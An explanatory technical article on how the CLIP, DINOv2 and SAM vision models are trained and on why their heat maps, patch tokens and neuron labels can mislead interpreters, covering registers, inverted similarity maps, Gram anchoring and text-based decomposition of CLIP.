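# Vision foundation models (CLIP, DINOv2, SAM): interpretability, inherited bias and hidden failures

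## How CLIP, DINOv2 and SAM are trained and used

Vision foundation models are large neural networks trained once on a very broad collection of images and then reused by others for many tasks. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, represents images and sentences in a shared space, so users can sort or search pictures by typing words. DINOv2, which Meta published in 2023, learns from images alone and produces general-purpose numerical features that other software can use. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), also from Meta in 2023, outlines whatever object a user clicks on.

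These models are built to be reused, which is also the reason to study them closely. A hospital that fits a small classifier on top of DINOv2, or a developer who connects CLIP to a chatbot, inherits whatever the model learned, including its faults.

### The vision transformer

DINOv2, SAM and the strongest versions of CLIP all use the vision transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted from language processing in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A ViT cuts the image into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image with 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns each patch's values into a vector, the patch token, and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The network also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token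 corresponds to no part of the image and starts out identical for every image.

The 197 vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the "Base" size and 32 in "Huge". In each layer, an attention step first gives every token a weighted mix of all the tokens, with weights that the network computes from the tokens themselves. A small network then processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token's existing value, so a token is a running sum of what each layer has contributed. The class token's final state is used as a summary of the whole image. A vector that represents an image or a text in this way is called an embedding. It has 768 numbers in ViT-Base and 1,280 in ViT-Huge.

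Very little of this design is specific to images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that the position vectors contain no information about the two-dimensional layout when training begins, so the network has to learn even which patches are neighbours from data. Attention connects distant patches from the first layer, so a patch token near the output can hold information from anywhere in the image. The designers fix only the shape of the vectors, and training determines what the numbers in them mean.

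The usual test of what an embedding contains is a linear probe. A researcher freezes the model, computes the embeddings of some labelled images and fits a linear classifier to them. The classifier gives each class one weight per number in the embedding and predicts the class with the highest weighted sum. If the probe can tell cats from dogs, the embedding contains that distinction in an easily accessible form, but the model itself may not use it. A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

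### CLIP: matching images with captions

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a vector. The text encoder is a transformer with 63 million parameters in its base size, and it accepts up to 76 word pieces. A final linear map for each encoder gives the two vectors the same number of dimensions, and the model then scales each vector to length 1. The dot product of an image embedding and a text embedding therefore equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

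Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. They had first tried training a network to predict the words of each caption, but a model that predicted only which words occurred, ignoring their order, learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) three times faster. Training the model to predict only which caption belonged to which image was another four times more efficient, so they chose this objective mostly for efficiency.

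Training proceeds in batches of N pairs, with N = 32,768. The model compares every image in the batch with every text, which makes over a billion combinations, and only 32,768 of them are real pairs. Write **x**ᵢ for the embedding of image i, **y**ᵢ for the embedding of its own caption and t for a positive scale factor. The loss is then

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}\right)$$

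Each fraction is a softmax, a formula that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The first fraction is the probability the model gives the right caption for image i among all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives the right image for caption i among all the images. The loss is called symmetric because both directions count equally. Training lowers the loss by pulling each real pair together and pushing all other combinations apart.

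The factor t is the inverse of the temperature and controls how sharply the softmax separates close scores. CLIP learns t along with its other parameters, starting from 1/0.07, or about 14. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that.

For each image, CLIP's loss treats every caption in the batch except the image's own as wrong. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* that this assumption is noisy. For example, a batch can contain two photographs of beaches, and either caption may suit both. Their model, SigLIP, keeps the assumption but replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-caption pair. The loss for a pair is log(1 + exp(−z(t **x**·**y** + b))), where z is 1 if the image and caption belong together and −1 otherwise, and b is a learned bias. This loss doesn't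 depend on the rest of the batch, which saves memory and gives better results than the softmax at batch sizes below about 16,000.

Either way, training requires only enough information to tell one caption from the others. Encoding a visual detail does not lower the loss if captions seldom mention it or if it never helps distinguish between them.

### Zero-shot classification, with an example

CLIP can classify images without training examples from the user, which is called zero-shot classification. The user lists the class names, the text encoder embeds each name, and the image encoder embeds the picture. CLIP then multiplies the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each name's embedding by t, applies the softmax and returns the class with the highest probability.

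Suppose the classes are "dog", "wolf" and "bicycle", and a picture's similarities to them are 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20. With t at its cap of 100 the scores become 28, 25 and 20. The softmax depends only on the differences. "Dog" beats "wolf" by 3, which makes it e³ ≈ 20 times as probable, and beats "bicycle" by 8, which makes it e⁸ ≈ 3,000 times as probable. The result:

| Class | Cosine similarity | Score at t = 100 | Probability | Probability if t were 14.3 |
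|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.28 | 28 | 95% | 51% |
| wolf | 0.25 | 25 | 5% | 33% |
| bicycle | 0.20 | 20 | 0.03% | 16% |

The last column uses the value of t at the start of training. The embeddings and the ranking are the same, but the top probability is much lower. The 95% probability comes from multiplying a gap of 0.03 between two cosines by a large number, so it doesn't estimate how often such pictures show a dog.

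The probabilities must also add up to 1 over the user's list. If the user removes "dog" from the list, "wolf" rises from 5% to 99.3%, although its similarity to the picture is still 0.25. If the picture showed something quite different and all three similarities fell by 0.15, the probabilities would not change. The rule cannot return "none of these" unless somebody adds a class for it, and even then that class is just one more text whose similarity is compared with the others.

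SigLIP is trained to give each image-text pair its own yes or no, so in principle it could judge each candidate class more independently. However, *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that zero-shot use of SigLIP typically still applies a softmax over the candidate classes. Because the learned bias b is added equally to every score, the softmax cancels it out, which discards the one quantity that could have separated a weak match from a strong one in absolute terms.

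The wording of the class names also affects accuracy. ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds, and the label "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. The web captions CLIP learned from are also rarely single words. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points over the bare label, and that averaging the text embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5. With these templates, their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

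That figure made CLIP famous, but zero-shot performance varies a great deal by task. In the same tests, zero-shot CLIP did poorly on satellite images, tumour detection in lymph nodes, counting objects and German traffic signs. Comparing it with linear probes helps to locate the problem, because both are linear classifiers on the image embedding and differ only in whether their weights come from the text encoder or from labelled examples. Radford and colleagues estimated how many labelled images per class a probe on CLIP's embeddings needs to match the zero-shot classifier. The median over their datasets was 5.4. ImageNet took 16 and one dataset an estimated 184, while on flower species and satellite images a probe with one example per class was already better.

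Probes trained on the full training sets did better than zero-shot classification on most datasets, usually by 10 to 25 points. In those cases, the image embedding held information that zero-shot classification with the class names did not use. A poor zero-shot score alone therefore does not show whether the problem is on the text side, the image side or both. If a well-trained probe also does poorly, the problem is more likely to be in the image embedding.

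### DINOv2: learning without text

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) argue in *DINOv2* that captions, which CLIP learns from, only approximate what an image contains, so a model trained on them may miss fine detail. They instead use self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the images themselves, and train on 142 million images.

The method uses two copies of the same network, a student and a teacher. The training procedure cuts several crops from one image and gives different crops to each. Both networks pass their class token through a small extra network, the head, which outputs a list of scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities: pₛ for the student, pₜ for the teacher. The image-level loss is the cross-entropy between the two,

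$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\sum p_t\log p_s$$

where the sum runs over the entries of the list. It is small when the student gives high probability to the entries that the teacher rates highly. Since the crops show different parts of the same scene, the student can succeed only by extracting something that they have in common, such as the kind of object or place.

The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's weights over past training steps, so the teacher has no outside knowledge. The two networks could satisfy the loss trivially by giving the same output for every image. To discourage this, the method rebalances the teacher's scores across the batch and adds a loss term that penalises embeddings that are too close together.

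The other main loss works on patches. The procedure hides some patches from the student but shows the teacher the full crop. At each hidden position i the student has to reproduce the teacher's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}=-\sum_i p_{ti}\log p_{si}$$

To predict the teacher's output for a hidden patch in the middle of a bird, the student must infer from the visible patches alone that a wing probably belongs there. This is why DINOv2's patch tokens are themselves useful for tasks such as segmentation or depth estimation, which require a prediction at every point of the image. Oquab and colleagues illustrate this by reducing the patch tokens of related images to their three main directions of variation and showing these as colours. The same parts have the same colour across changes of pose and style, and sometimes across different kinds of object.

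The largest DINOv2 model has 1.1 billion parameters and produces an embedding of 1,536 numbers, and the smaller models learn to reproduce its outputs. The team reports that these models outperform OpenCLIP, the best open reproduction of CLIP at the time, on most of the benchmarks they ran. However, none of the models can name what is in an image, so DINOv2 in this form cannot do zero-shot classification. The entries in its score lists are categories that emerged in training and that nobody defined. To classify an image as a dog with DINOv2, someone has to train a probe on labelled images, and the result depends on those labels as well as on the model.

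### SAM: from a click to a mask

SAM takes an image and a prompt, such as a click or a box, and returns a mask, the set of pixels it assigns to one object. Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues built it from three parts in *Segment Anything* (2023).

SAM's image encoder is a ViT-Huge pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. It turns a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of vectors with 256 numbers each. This step takes the most computation, but it runs only once per image. The prompt encoder turns a click into a single vector, the sum of a code for its location and a learned vector for "foreground" or "background". A box becomes two such vectors, one for each of two opposite corners. The mask decoder then uses two layers of attention to exchange information between the prompt vectors and the image grid. It processes an output token together with the prompt vectors and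 turns this token into a small linear classifier. The decoder applies the classifier at every location of an enlarged grid to decide whether that location belongs to the object. The prompt encoder and decoder together take about 50 milliseconds in a web browser, so a user can click again and see the mask change immediately.

A single click is often ambiguous, since a point on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it. A network with one output would learn to average the valid masks, and the result would match neither object. SAM therefore produces three candidate masks for a single click, often a whole object, a part of it and a smaller part within that part. Training uses only the candidate with the lowest loss, so the other two can represent other readings of the click. A separate output estimates each candidate's intersection over union (IoU) with the true mask, which is the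 area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover. SAM ranks the candidates by this estimate. When the user gives several prompts, ambiguity is rarer and SAM returns one mask.

SAM's accuracy depends partly on how it ranks its three candidate masks. Kirillov and colleagues compared SAM with RITM, the strongest earlier click-based tool in their tests, on 23 datasets. SAM's top-ranked mask did better on 16 of them. When the researchers instead used whichever of the three candidates best matched the reference, SAM did better on all 23. Its shortfall on the other seven datasets therefore came from which candidate it ranked first. Not all of this shortfall is SAM's error, because a click may have several valid answers and the reference data contain only one.

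SAM's training simulated a person marking an object in an image. It started with a random click or a loose box, then added up to eight clicks where the current mask was wrong, scoring the mask after every round. The training data contain over a billion masks on 11 million photographs but no object names, so SAM learned to find the boundaries of objects without learning to identify them. Annotators drew masks by hand in the early stages and were advised to label things they could name, but the team did not collect the names.

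### Successors and reuse

All three model families have newer members. In February 2025, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced a multilingual successor to SigLIP and reported that it outperformed the original at every model size in zero-shot classification and image-text retrieval. In August 2025, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model with 7 billion parameters and Gram anchoring, a remedy for patch tokens that deteriorate in long training runs. Meta released SAM 3 in November 2025 (*New Segment Anything Models Make it Easier to Detect Objects*, 2025). It accepts short phrases as prompts, and *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one model that detects, segments and tracks objects. Meta's *SAM 3.1* update (2026), dated 27 March 2026, tracks up to 16 objects in a video in a single pass and doubles the speed for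 videos with a medium number of objects.

The families have also begun to merge. SAM's original image encoder was trained without captions. According to Meta, SAM 3 takes its image and text encoders from the company's Perception Encoder, which, like CLIP, was trained on image-text pairs. Findings about the CLIP family may therefore be relevant to current segmentation models in a way they were not in 2023, though only testing can show whether a particular flaw carries over.

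Most people use these encoders as part of a larger system. A multimodal language model, such as a chatbot that accepts pictures, commonly uses a pretrained image encoder to turn a picture into a series of vectors, which the language model processes alongside the words. Tschannen and colleagues tested SigLIP 2 for this use, among others. In such a design the language model receives only the vectors, not the pixels, so it cannot use any detail that the encoder has discarded. Siméoni and colleagues list image generation, 3D reconstruction, video understanding and robotics among the other fields that use patch tokens from pretrained transformers, and they mention that DINOv2's training method has been applied to tissue samples in pathology. SAM 3 runs in the furniture preview on Facebook Marketplace and helped to outline animals in over 10,000 wildlife videos. Meta also describes a setup in which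 a multimodal language model calls SAM 3 as a tool, inspects the masks and tries another phrase if they do not fit.

### What comes out, and why it is hard to read

CLIP returns one vector per image, and a user normally sees only that vector's similarity to some text. The similarity is a sum of hundreds of products of numbers that have no documented meaning. A user can't tell from a score of 0.28 for "a photo of a dog" whether it came from the dog, the lead, the lawn or a sign with the word "dog" on it.

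DINOv2 gives researchers more vectors to examine, one for the image and one for every patch, but it has no text encoder to help describe them. Researchers have to name a direction in its embedding using a probe's labels or by looking at the images whose vectors point that way. With CLIP, they can also use the text encoder to find candidate descriptions, though these may be misleading.

Anyone can see whether a SAM mask follows the edge of a cup, so SAM's output looks the easiest of the three to check, but the mask has no label and doesn't show why the model drew the boundary there. The quality score that comes with the mask is only the model's own prediction of how well the mask overlaps the object, made without the object's true outline. The information SAM uses to choose between outlining a shirt and outlining the person wearing it is in a grid of 4,096 vectors that the user never sees.

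## Why heat maps and patch tokens can mislead

The simplest way to find out which part of a picture a ViT responds to is to colour the picture patch by patch. An attention map colours each patch by its attention weight. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and researchers usually take the weight that the class token gives each patch token in the last layer, averaged over the heads. A patch-similarity map instead compares each patch token with a label. For CLIP, researchers pass each patch token through the final linear map, which CLIP itself applies only to the class token, and compute the result's cosine similarity to the text embedding of, say, "a photo of a dog". For a classifier trained on labels, they apply its output layer to each patch token and use the score for "dog".

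Both maps place a token's value over the patch where the token started. By the late layers, attention has mixed information from all over the image into every token, so a patch token may no longer describe its own patch. Bright patches on a dog therefore don't by themselves show that the model recognised the dog there. The practice of decoding single tokens comes from language models, whose output layer processes every token. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) points out that training fits an image encoder's output layer only to the class token.

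### High-norm tokens and registers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that LOST, a method that uses a ViT's internal features to locate objects without labels, worked well with the original DINO but poorly with DINOv2. DINOv2's attention maps also had isolated bright spots in the background, often on plain areas. These problems appeared even though DINOv2 has a training loss for patches, which should make its patch tokens among the most faithful.

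The tokens at these spots had a much larger norm, or vector length. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150 and were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, where the model loses little by discarding the local content.

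Darcet and colleagues then fitted linear probes to single tokens to see what they contained:

| What the probe predicts | Normal patch token | Outlier token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |

An outlier token in a patch of empty sky holds little information about its own position but a lot about which aircraft is in the picture. Darcet and colleagues infer that the model detects redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. If so, a bright spot in the sky on an attention map means that the class token is drawing on information stored there, and the sky itself may be irrelevant.

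They found such outliers in OpenCLIP and in DeiT-III, a ViT trained on labels, but not in the original DINO. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests and confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2. They also found outliers in the base-size OpenCLIP and the small DeiT-III, so model size alone can't be the cause. The cause remains unknown. In DINOv2 Large, they saw bright spots in the attention map at tokens with ordinary norms, so checking the norms is not enough to rule out misleading spots.

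One recent result conflicts with the idea that outliers store global information. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) split DINOv2 activations into simpler components and found that those from high-norm tokens mostly corresponded to texture and background. However, I would not give this result much weight as evidence about outliers in the 2023 sense of the term.

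Darcet and colleagues found no outliers in the small DINOv2 model. Varma and colleagues studied the same model and simply selected the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms at one layer.

Darcet and colleagues propose adding register tokens, extra learned vectors that enter the network alongside the patches and are discarded at the output. In models trained with registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches. A probe on a single register identified aircraft types with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for outlier tokens in the same model trained without registers, so the stored information had moved to the registers. With DINOv2, adding registers raised the share of images in which LOST correctly located an object from 35.3% to 55.4% on a standard test set. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation.

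OpenCLIP didn't benefit in the same way, and its LOST score fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. Darcet and colleagues trace this to the value vectors, which an attention step weights and passes on. In OpenCLIP these vectors seem to filter out the outliers even without registers. A patch can therefore receive a large attention weight and still contribute little, which is another reason not to read an attention map as a map of importance.

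Retraining a large model to add registers is expensive, and two papers from 2025 avoid it. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outliers in a base-size OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. They added a blank token to the input, copied each of these neurons' highest activation to it and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outliers moved to the blank token. DINOv2's LOST score rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, against 56.2% for a version trained with registers, and OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet did not change. When they set the neurons to zero without copying the activations to the blank token, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by about 20%, so the model needs the outliers on some token.

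The same technique can put outliers on any chosen patch. Jiang and colleagues used it on photographs containing a written word meant to make CLIP misclassify the object. Moving the outliers onto the word cut the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%. Because this intervention changed the model's answers, it gives stronger evidence than a probe does that an outlier displaces the local content of its patch.

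Artifacts in patch tokens do not move with the image when it is shifted. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, use this to remove much of the noise by averaging a frozen model's patch tokens over many shifted and mirrored copies of an image. They then train a copy of the model with added registers to reproduce the average. CLIP's mean segmentation score over eight benchmarks rose from 32.2 with a basic method of reading its patch tokens to 41.9 with this training. They also report artifact tokens with low norms, so a method that searches only for high norms will miss some artifacts.

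Registers also don't fix a broader problem, which is that the patch token most similar to the class token often lies outside the object. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, measured how often that token lies inside a box around the object. For OpenCLIP's ViT, it did in 39.8% of images without registers and 37.6% with them, compared with 53.9% for an OpenCLIP model built on a ResNet, an older kind of network that combines information from neighbouring pixels first.

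### Inverted scores in CLIP

In CLIP, the background often matches an object's name better than the object does. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) calls this "opposite visualization", and *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) finds low similarity between the individual words for an object and the patches that contain it. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) reports the same reversal for phrases that refer to one particular object in an image.

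Schaffer and colleagues measured how widespread it is. For each image in PartImageNet++, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, they computed the average patch score inside the outline, S_obj, and outside it, S_bg. Their measure for a model is the share of images in which the object scores higher:

$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{\text{number of images with }S_{\text{obj}}>S_{\text{bg}}}{\text{number of images}}$$

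They call a model aligned if this share is at least two thirds, inverted if it is below one third, and unexplainable in between. They used the second-to-last layer when the last layer's patch tokens had no influence on the training loss.

| Models | Number tested | Images where the object scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 3 | 2.0–4.3% |
| MetaCLIP, a reproduction of CLIP | 5 | 1.5–4.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 17 | 2.0–13.8% |
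| SigLIP with a class token | 1 | 22.5% |
| Ordinary ViT classifiers | 12 | 70.5–98.7% |
| DINOv2 with a classifier added | 8 | 41.1–97.9% |
| DeiT classifiers | 3 | 1.4–92.2% |
| ViTs trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 2 | 6.4–14.4% |

All 26 models trained on image-text pairs had inverted maps, while 19 of the 25 classifiers had aligned ones. Among the classifiers, inverted maps are associated with sharpness-aware minimisation, which differs only in how it adjusts the weights during training. These models still classify well, so an inverted map does not mean the model is broken. Registers do not prevent the problem either, as the "Large" DINOv2 scored 63.5% without them and 41.1% with them.

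The SigLIP row is a control for CLIP's softmax, which makes all the captions in a batch compete and might therefore have caused the inversion. SigLIP's loss evaluates each image-text pair separately, but the published SigLIP models have no class token, so Schaffer and colleagues trained a version with one on 400 million pairs. This model was inverted too, so inversion doesn't require the softmax, although a single model can't show whether the softmax makes it stronger.

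Their explanation is that the training loss doesn't determine how the patches score. They prove this for a small transformer with one attention layer, in which a number α sets how strongly, and with what sign, attention passes on the contents of the tokens. The following made-up numbers illustrate the idea. Suppose an object patch holds 6 units of evidence for "dog" and each of two background patches holds 1. The network stores each amount divided by α, and attention adds up the stored amounts, multiplies the sum by α and adds the result to every token. The class token starts at 0, so it always ends at 8:

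| α | Class token | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 + 8 = 14 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| −1 | 8 | −6 + 8 = 2 | −1 + 8 = 7 |
| −100 | 8 | −0.06 + 8 = 7.94 | −0.01 + 8 = 7.99 |

The prediction and the loss are the same in all three rows, but the heat map is aligned in the first, inverted in the second and almost flat in the third.

This shows that inversion doesn't harm the model, but it doesn't explain why CLIP is inverted. Schaffer and colleagues also trained small ViTs on artificial images with an object patch on a noisy background. The relative strength of object and background affected how often inversion occurred, and sometimes the random starting point alone determined whether a model became inverted. They conclude that CLIP's patch tokens may not need fixing.

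Shi and colleagues argue that training on whole-image labels encourages the network to spread information about the object into the more numerous background tokens. When they restricted attention in a small ViT to nearby patches, the most class-like patch fell on the object in 59.8% of images instead of 50.1%, but classification accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%. This supports their view that long-range attention contributes to this spread, but it also shows that long-range attention helps the model classify images.

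The two papers seem to disagree about ordinary classifiers, which Schaffer and colleagues find aligned and Shi and colleagues find biased towards the background. But they use different scores: Schaffer and colleagues apply the output layer to each patch and compare averages, whereas Shi and colleagues compare patches with the class token and look only at the highest-scoring one. Two reasonable heat maps of the same kind of network can therefore highlight different regions.

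Inversion also matters for multimodal language models that save computation by dropping most patch tokens before the language model processes them. *AnchorPrune* (2026) compared two ways of choosing which tokens to keep in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses a CLIP encoder. Prioritizing patches with low similarity to the text produced better benchmark scores than prioritizing those with high similarity. The paper does not claim that CLIP's similarities are inverted everywhere.

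### Patch tokens that deteriorate in long training

DINOv3 was trained with registers, and its patch norms stayed stable, but its patch tokens still deteriorated. In probes run during training, Siméoni and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy, measured from the class token, kept improving, while segmentation, measured from the patch tokens, declined after about 200,000 steps. In the 7-billion-parameter model, segmentation fell below its early level. Maps of the similarity between one chosen patch and all the others were smooth and well localised at 200,000 steps, but by 600,000 many unrelated patches had become similar to the chosen one. Patch tokens also grew more similar to the class token, which suggests that they were losing local information.

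Gram anchoring counters this by using an early checkpoint of the model, from before the decline, as a reference. Let **X**_S be a matrix with one row for each patch token of the model in training, scaled to length 1, and **X**_G the same matrix for the reference. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}}=\left\|\mathbf{X}_S\mathbf{X}_S^{\top}-\mathbf{X}_G\mathbf{X}_G^{\top}\right\|_F^2$$

Each product is a Gram matrix, a table of the cosine similarities between all pairs of patches, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the two tables. If a dog's ear patch and a lawn patch have a similarity of 0.2 in the reference and 0.6 in the current model, that entry adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the loss. The patch vectors can change as long as their similarities to one another stay close to the reference.

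Siméoni and colleagues added this loss only after a million training steps, but it still repaired badly degraded patch tokens. Gains were clear within 10,000 steps. On ADE20k, a segmentation benchmark, the score rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the reference processed images at twice the resolution. ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 88.2% to 88.0%. A reference taken from the millionth step worked worse because its patch similarities had already degraded.

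### How to test a heat map

A similarity map of DINOv3 patches is good evidence of which parts of a picture the model represents alike, and an attention map accurately records how one layer weighted its tokens, but neither shows which pixels led to a prediction. A patch-to-label map can help locate objects if someone has first compared it with outlined objects for the same model and layer. Even then, the result may not hold for every class. In the second-to-last layer of DINOv2 Large, Schaffer and colleagues found inverted maps for animals and no clear pattern for other objects.

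To test whether a region matters to the prediction, researchers have to change the image. Shi and colleagues did this with a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels. They ranked the patches by similarity to the class token, masked some of them in the input image and ran the model again. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking the lowest-scoring 70% cut accuracy by up to 60%, which suggests that the prediction depended more on the low-scoring patches than on the high-scoring ones.

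Deleting part of an image can also confirm a suspected cause of error. In the experiment with misleading words, Jiang and colleagues also covered the text with the image region's average colour, and the attack's success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.6%. This is direct evidence that the text caused most of those errors.

A deletion test needs a comparison with deleting random patches, because an image with holes is unlike the training images and may confuse the model wherever the holes are. The filling can itself act as a cue, so it helps to try more than one, such as a flat colour and a blur. If deleting an object changes nothing, the model may have ignored it, as CLIP tends to do with objects away from the centre, or the rest of the scene may have been enough to give the same answer. Deleting the surroundings and keeping the object helps to distinguish these two explanations.

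## Describing CLIP's internal parts in words

A heat map can at best show where in a picture a model gets its information, not what that information is about. With CLIP, researchers can try to describe the information in words, because they can compare any vector in the shared image-text space with the embedding of a phrase. They have labelled attention heads, directions inside a head and whole image embeddings this way. People wrote the earliest labels, which were for single neurons, by looking at pictures.

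### Neurons that respond to a subject in any form

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP models built on a ResNet. For each neuron in a late layer, they collected the images that activated it most. They also used feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an artificial image to maximise the neuron's activation. Finally, they made images of written English words to see which words the neuron responded to. A person then looked at the results and chose a label for the neuron.

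Neuron 244 in one CLIP model responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues call neurons like this multimodal. By contrast, a person-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn faces or text. The text in these tests is writing inside the picture, and CLIP's text encoder is not used. The response to writing helps explain why a written word can make CLIP misclassify an object.

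Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers could find no meaning for the remaining 6%.

Even a good label describes only part of a neuron's range of activation. Researchers sorted about 650 images by how strongly they activated a "Donald Trump" neuron in CLIP. At activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. At lower levels, the neuron also responded to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. Looking only at the top images therefore makes the neuron seem much more selective than it is.

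Many things CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same work, reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the team found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lies in a direction (a particular combination of many neurons) or in something more complicated.

### Writing the embedding as a sum

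Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, looked for such directions in the vision transformer versions of CLIP. They started from the fact that the class token is a running sum of what each layer adds to it. CLIP's final linear map P turns this sum into the image embedding, and a linear map of a sum is the sum of the mapped parts. Before CLIP scales it to length 1, the embedding is therefore

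$$\mathbf{e}=P\mathbf{z}_0+\sum_{l,h,i}\mathbf{c}_{i,l,h}+\sum_l P\mathbf{m}_l,\qquad \mathbf{c}_{i,l,h}=\alpha_{i,l,h}\,P\,W_{l,h}\,\mathbf{z}_{i,l-1}$$

Here **z**₀ is the class token's starting value, and **m**ₗ is what the small per-token network (the MLP) in layer l adds to the class token. The middle sum covers attention. In head h of layer l, the class token gives token i the weight α, and the head's fixed matrix W transforms that token's current state **z** before passing it on. (CLIP also normalises the class token before applying P, which the researchers handle by rescaling the terms.)

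Every **c** is a vector in the shared space, so its dot product with the embedding of "a photo of a dog" is that piece's contribution to the dog score. Adding one head's pieces over all tokens gives that head's contribution, and adding one patch's pieces over all layers and heads gives that patch's contribution.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which parts matter by replacing a part's contribution with its average over ImageNet's validation images and measuring zero-shot accuracy again. In OpenCLIP's ViT-L, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, replacing the contributions of all the MLPs lowered accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing those of the first 20 attention layers also made little difference, but replacing those of the last four as well reduced accuracy drastically. Zero-shot classification therefore relies mostly on the 64 heads in these four layers.

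The earlier layers and the MLPs may still be essential, because the test removes only what a part adds directly to the class token. Later layers still receive that part's output.

The sums over patches give a heat map of what the class token received from each patch, whereas the inverted CLIP maps described earlier show what each patch token resembles at the end. Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted the average map over all ImageNet class names and applied a threshold to separate object from background. This classified 75.2% of pixels correctly on a set of outlined ImageNet objects, compared with 65.7% for raw attention weights and 70.3% for the best earlier method on this measure. But the decomposition can't undo the mixing of information between patches in earlier layers.

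### TextSpan: choosing sentences for a head

TextSpan, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues use to label a head, takes the head's contributions for a large set of images and a pool of candidate sentences. Their pool had 3,498 sentences, which they generated with ChatGPT. After projecting the sentence embeddings onto the space that the head's outputs span, TextSpan proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the dot product of every sentence with the head's output for every image.
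2. Select the sentence whose dot products vary most from image to image.
3. Remove the direction of that sentence from all the head's outputs and from all the other sentences.
4. Repeat until the list has the desired length, for example 60 sentences.

The second step uses variance because a sentence that scores equally high on every image reveals nothing about what the head distinguishes. The third step prevents the list from filling up with synonyms. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a head's outputs for four images are (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1):

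| Candidate | Vector | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 16 | already selected |
| "crimson" | (0.8, 0.6) | 10.6 | 0.36 |
| "striped" | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

"Crimson" has the second-highest variance at first, but nearly all of it comes from its overlap with "red". Once TextSpan removes the "red" direction, "striped" is the better choice.

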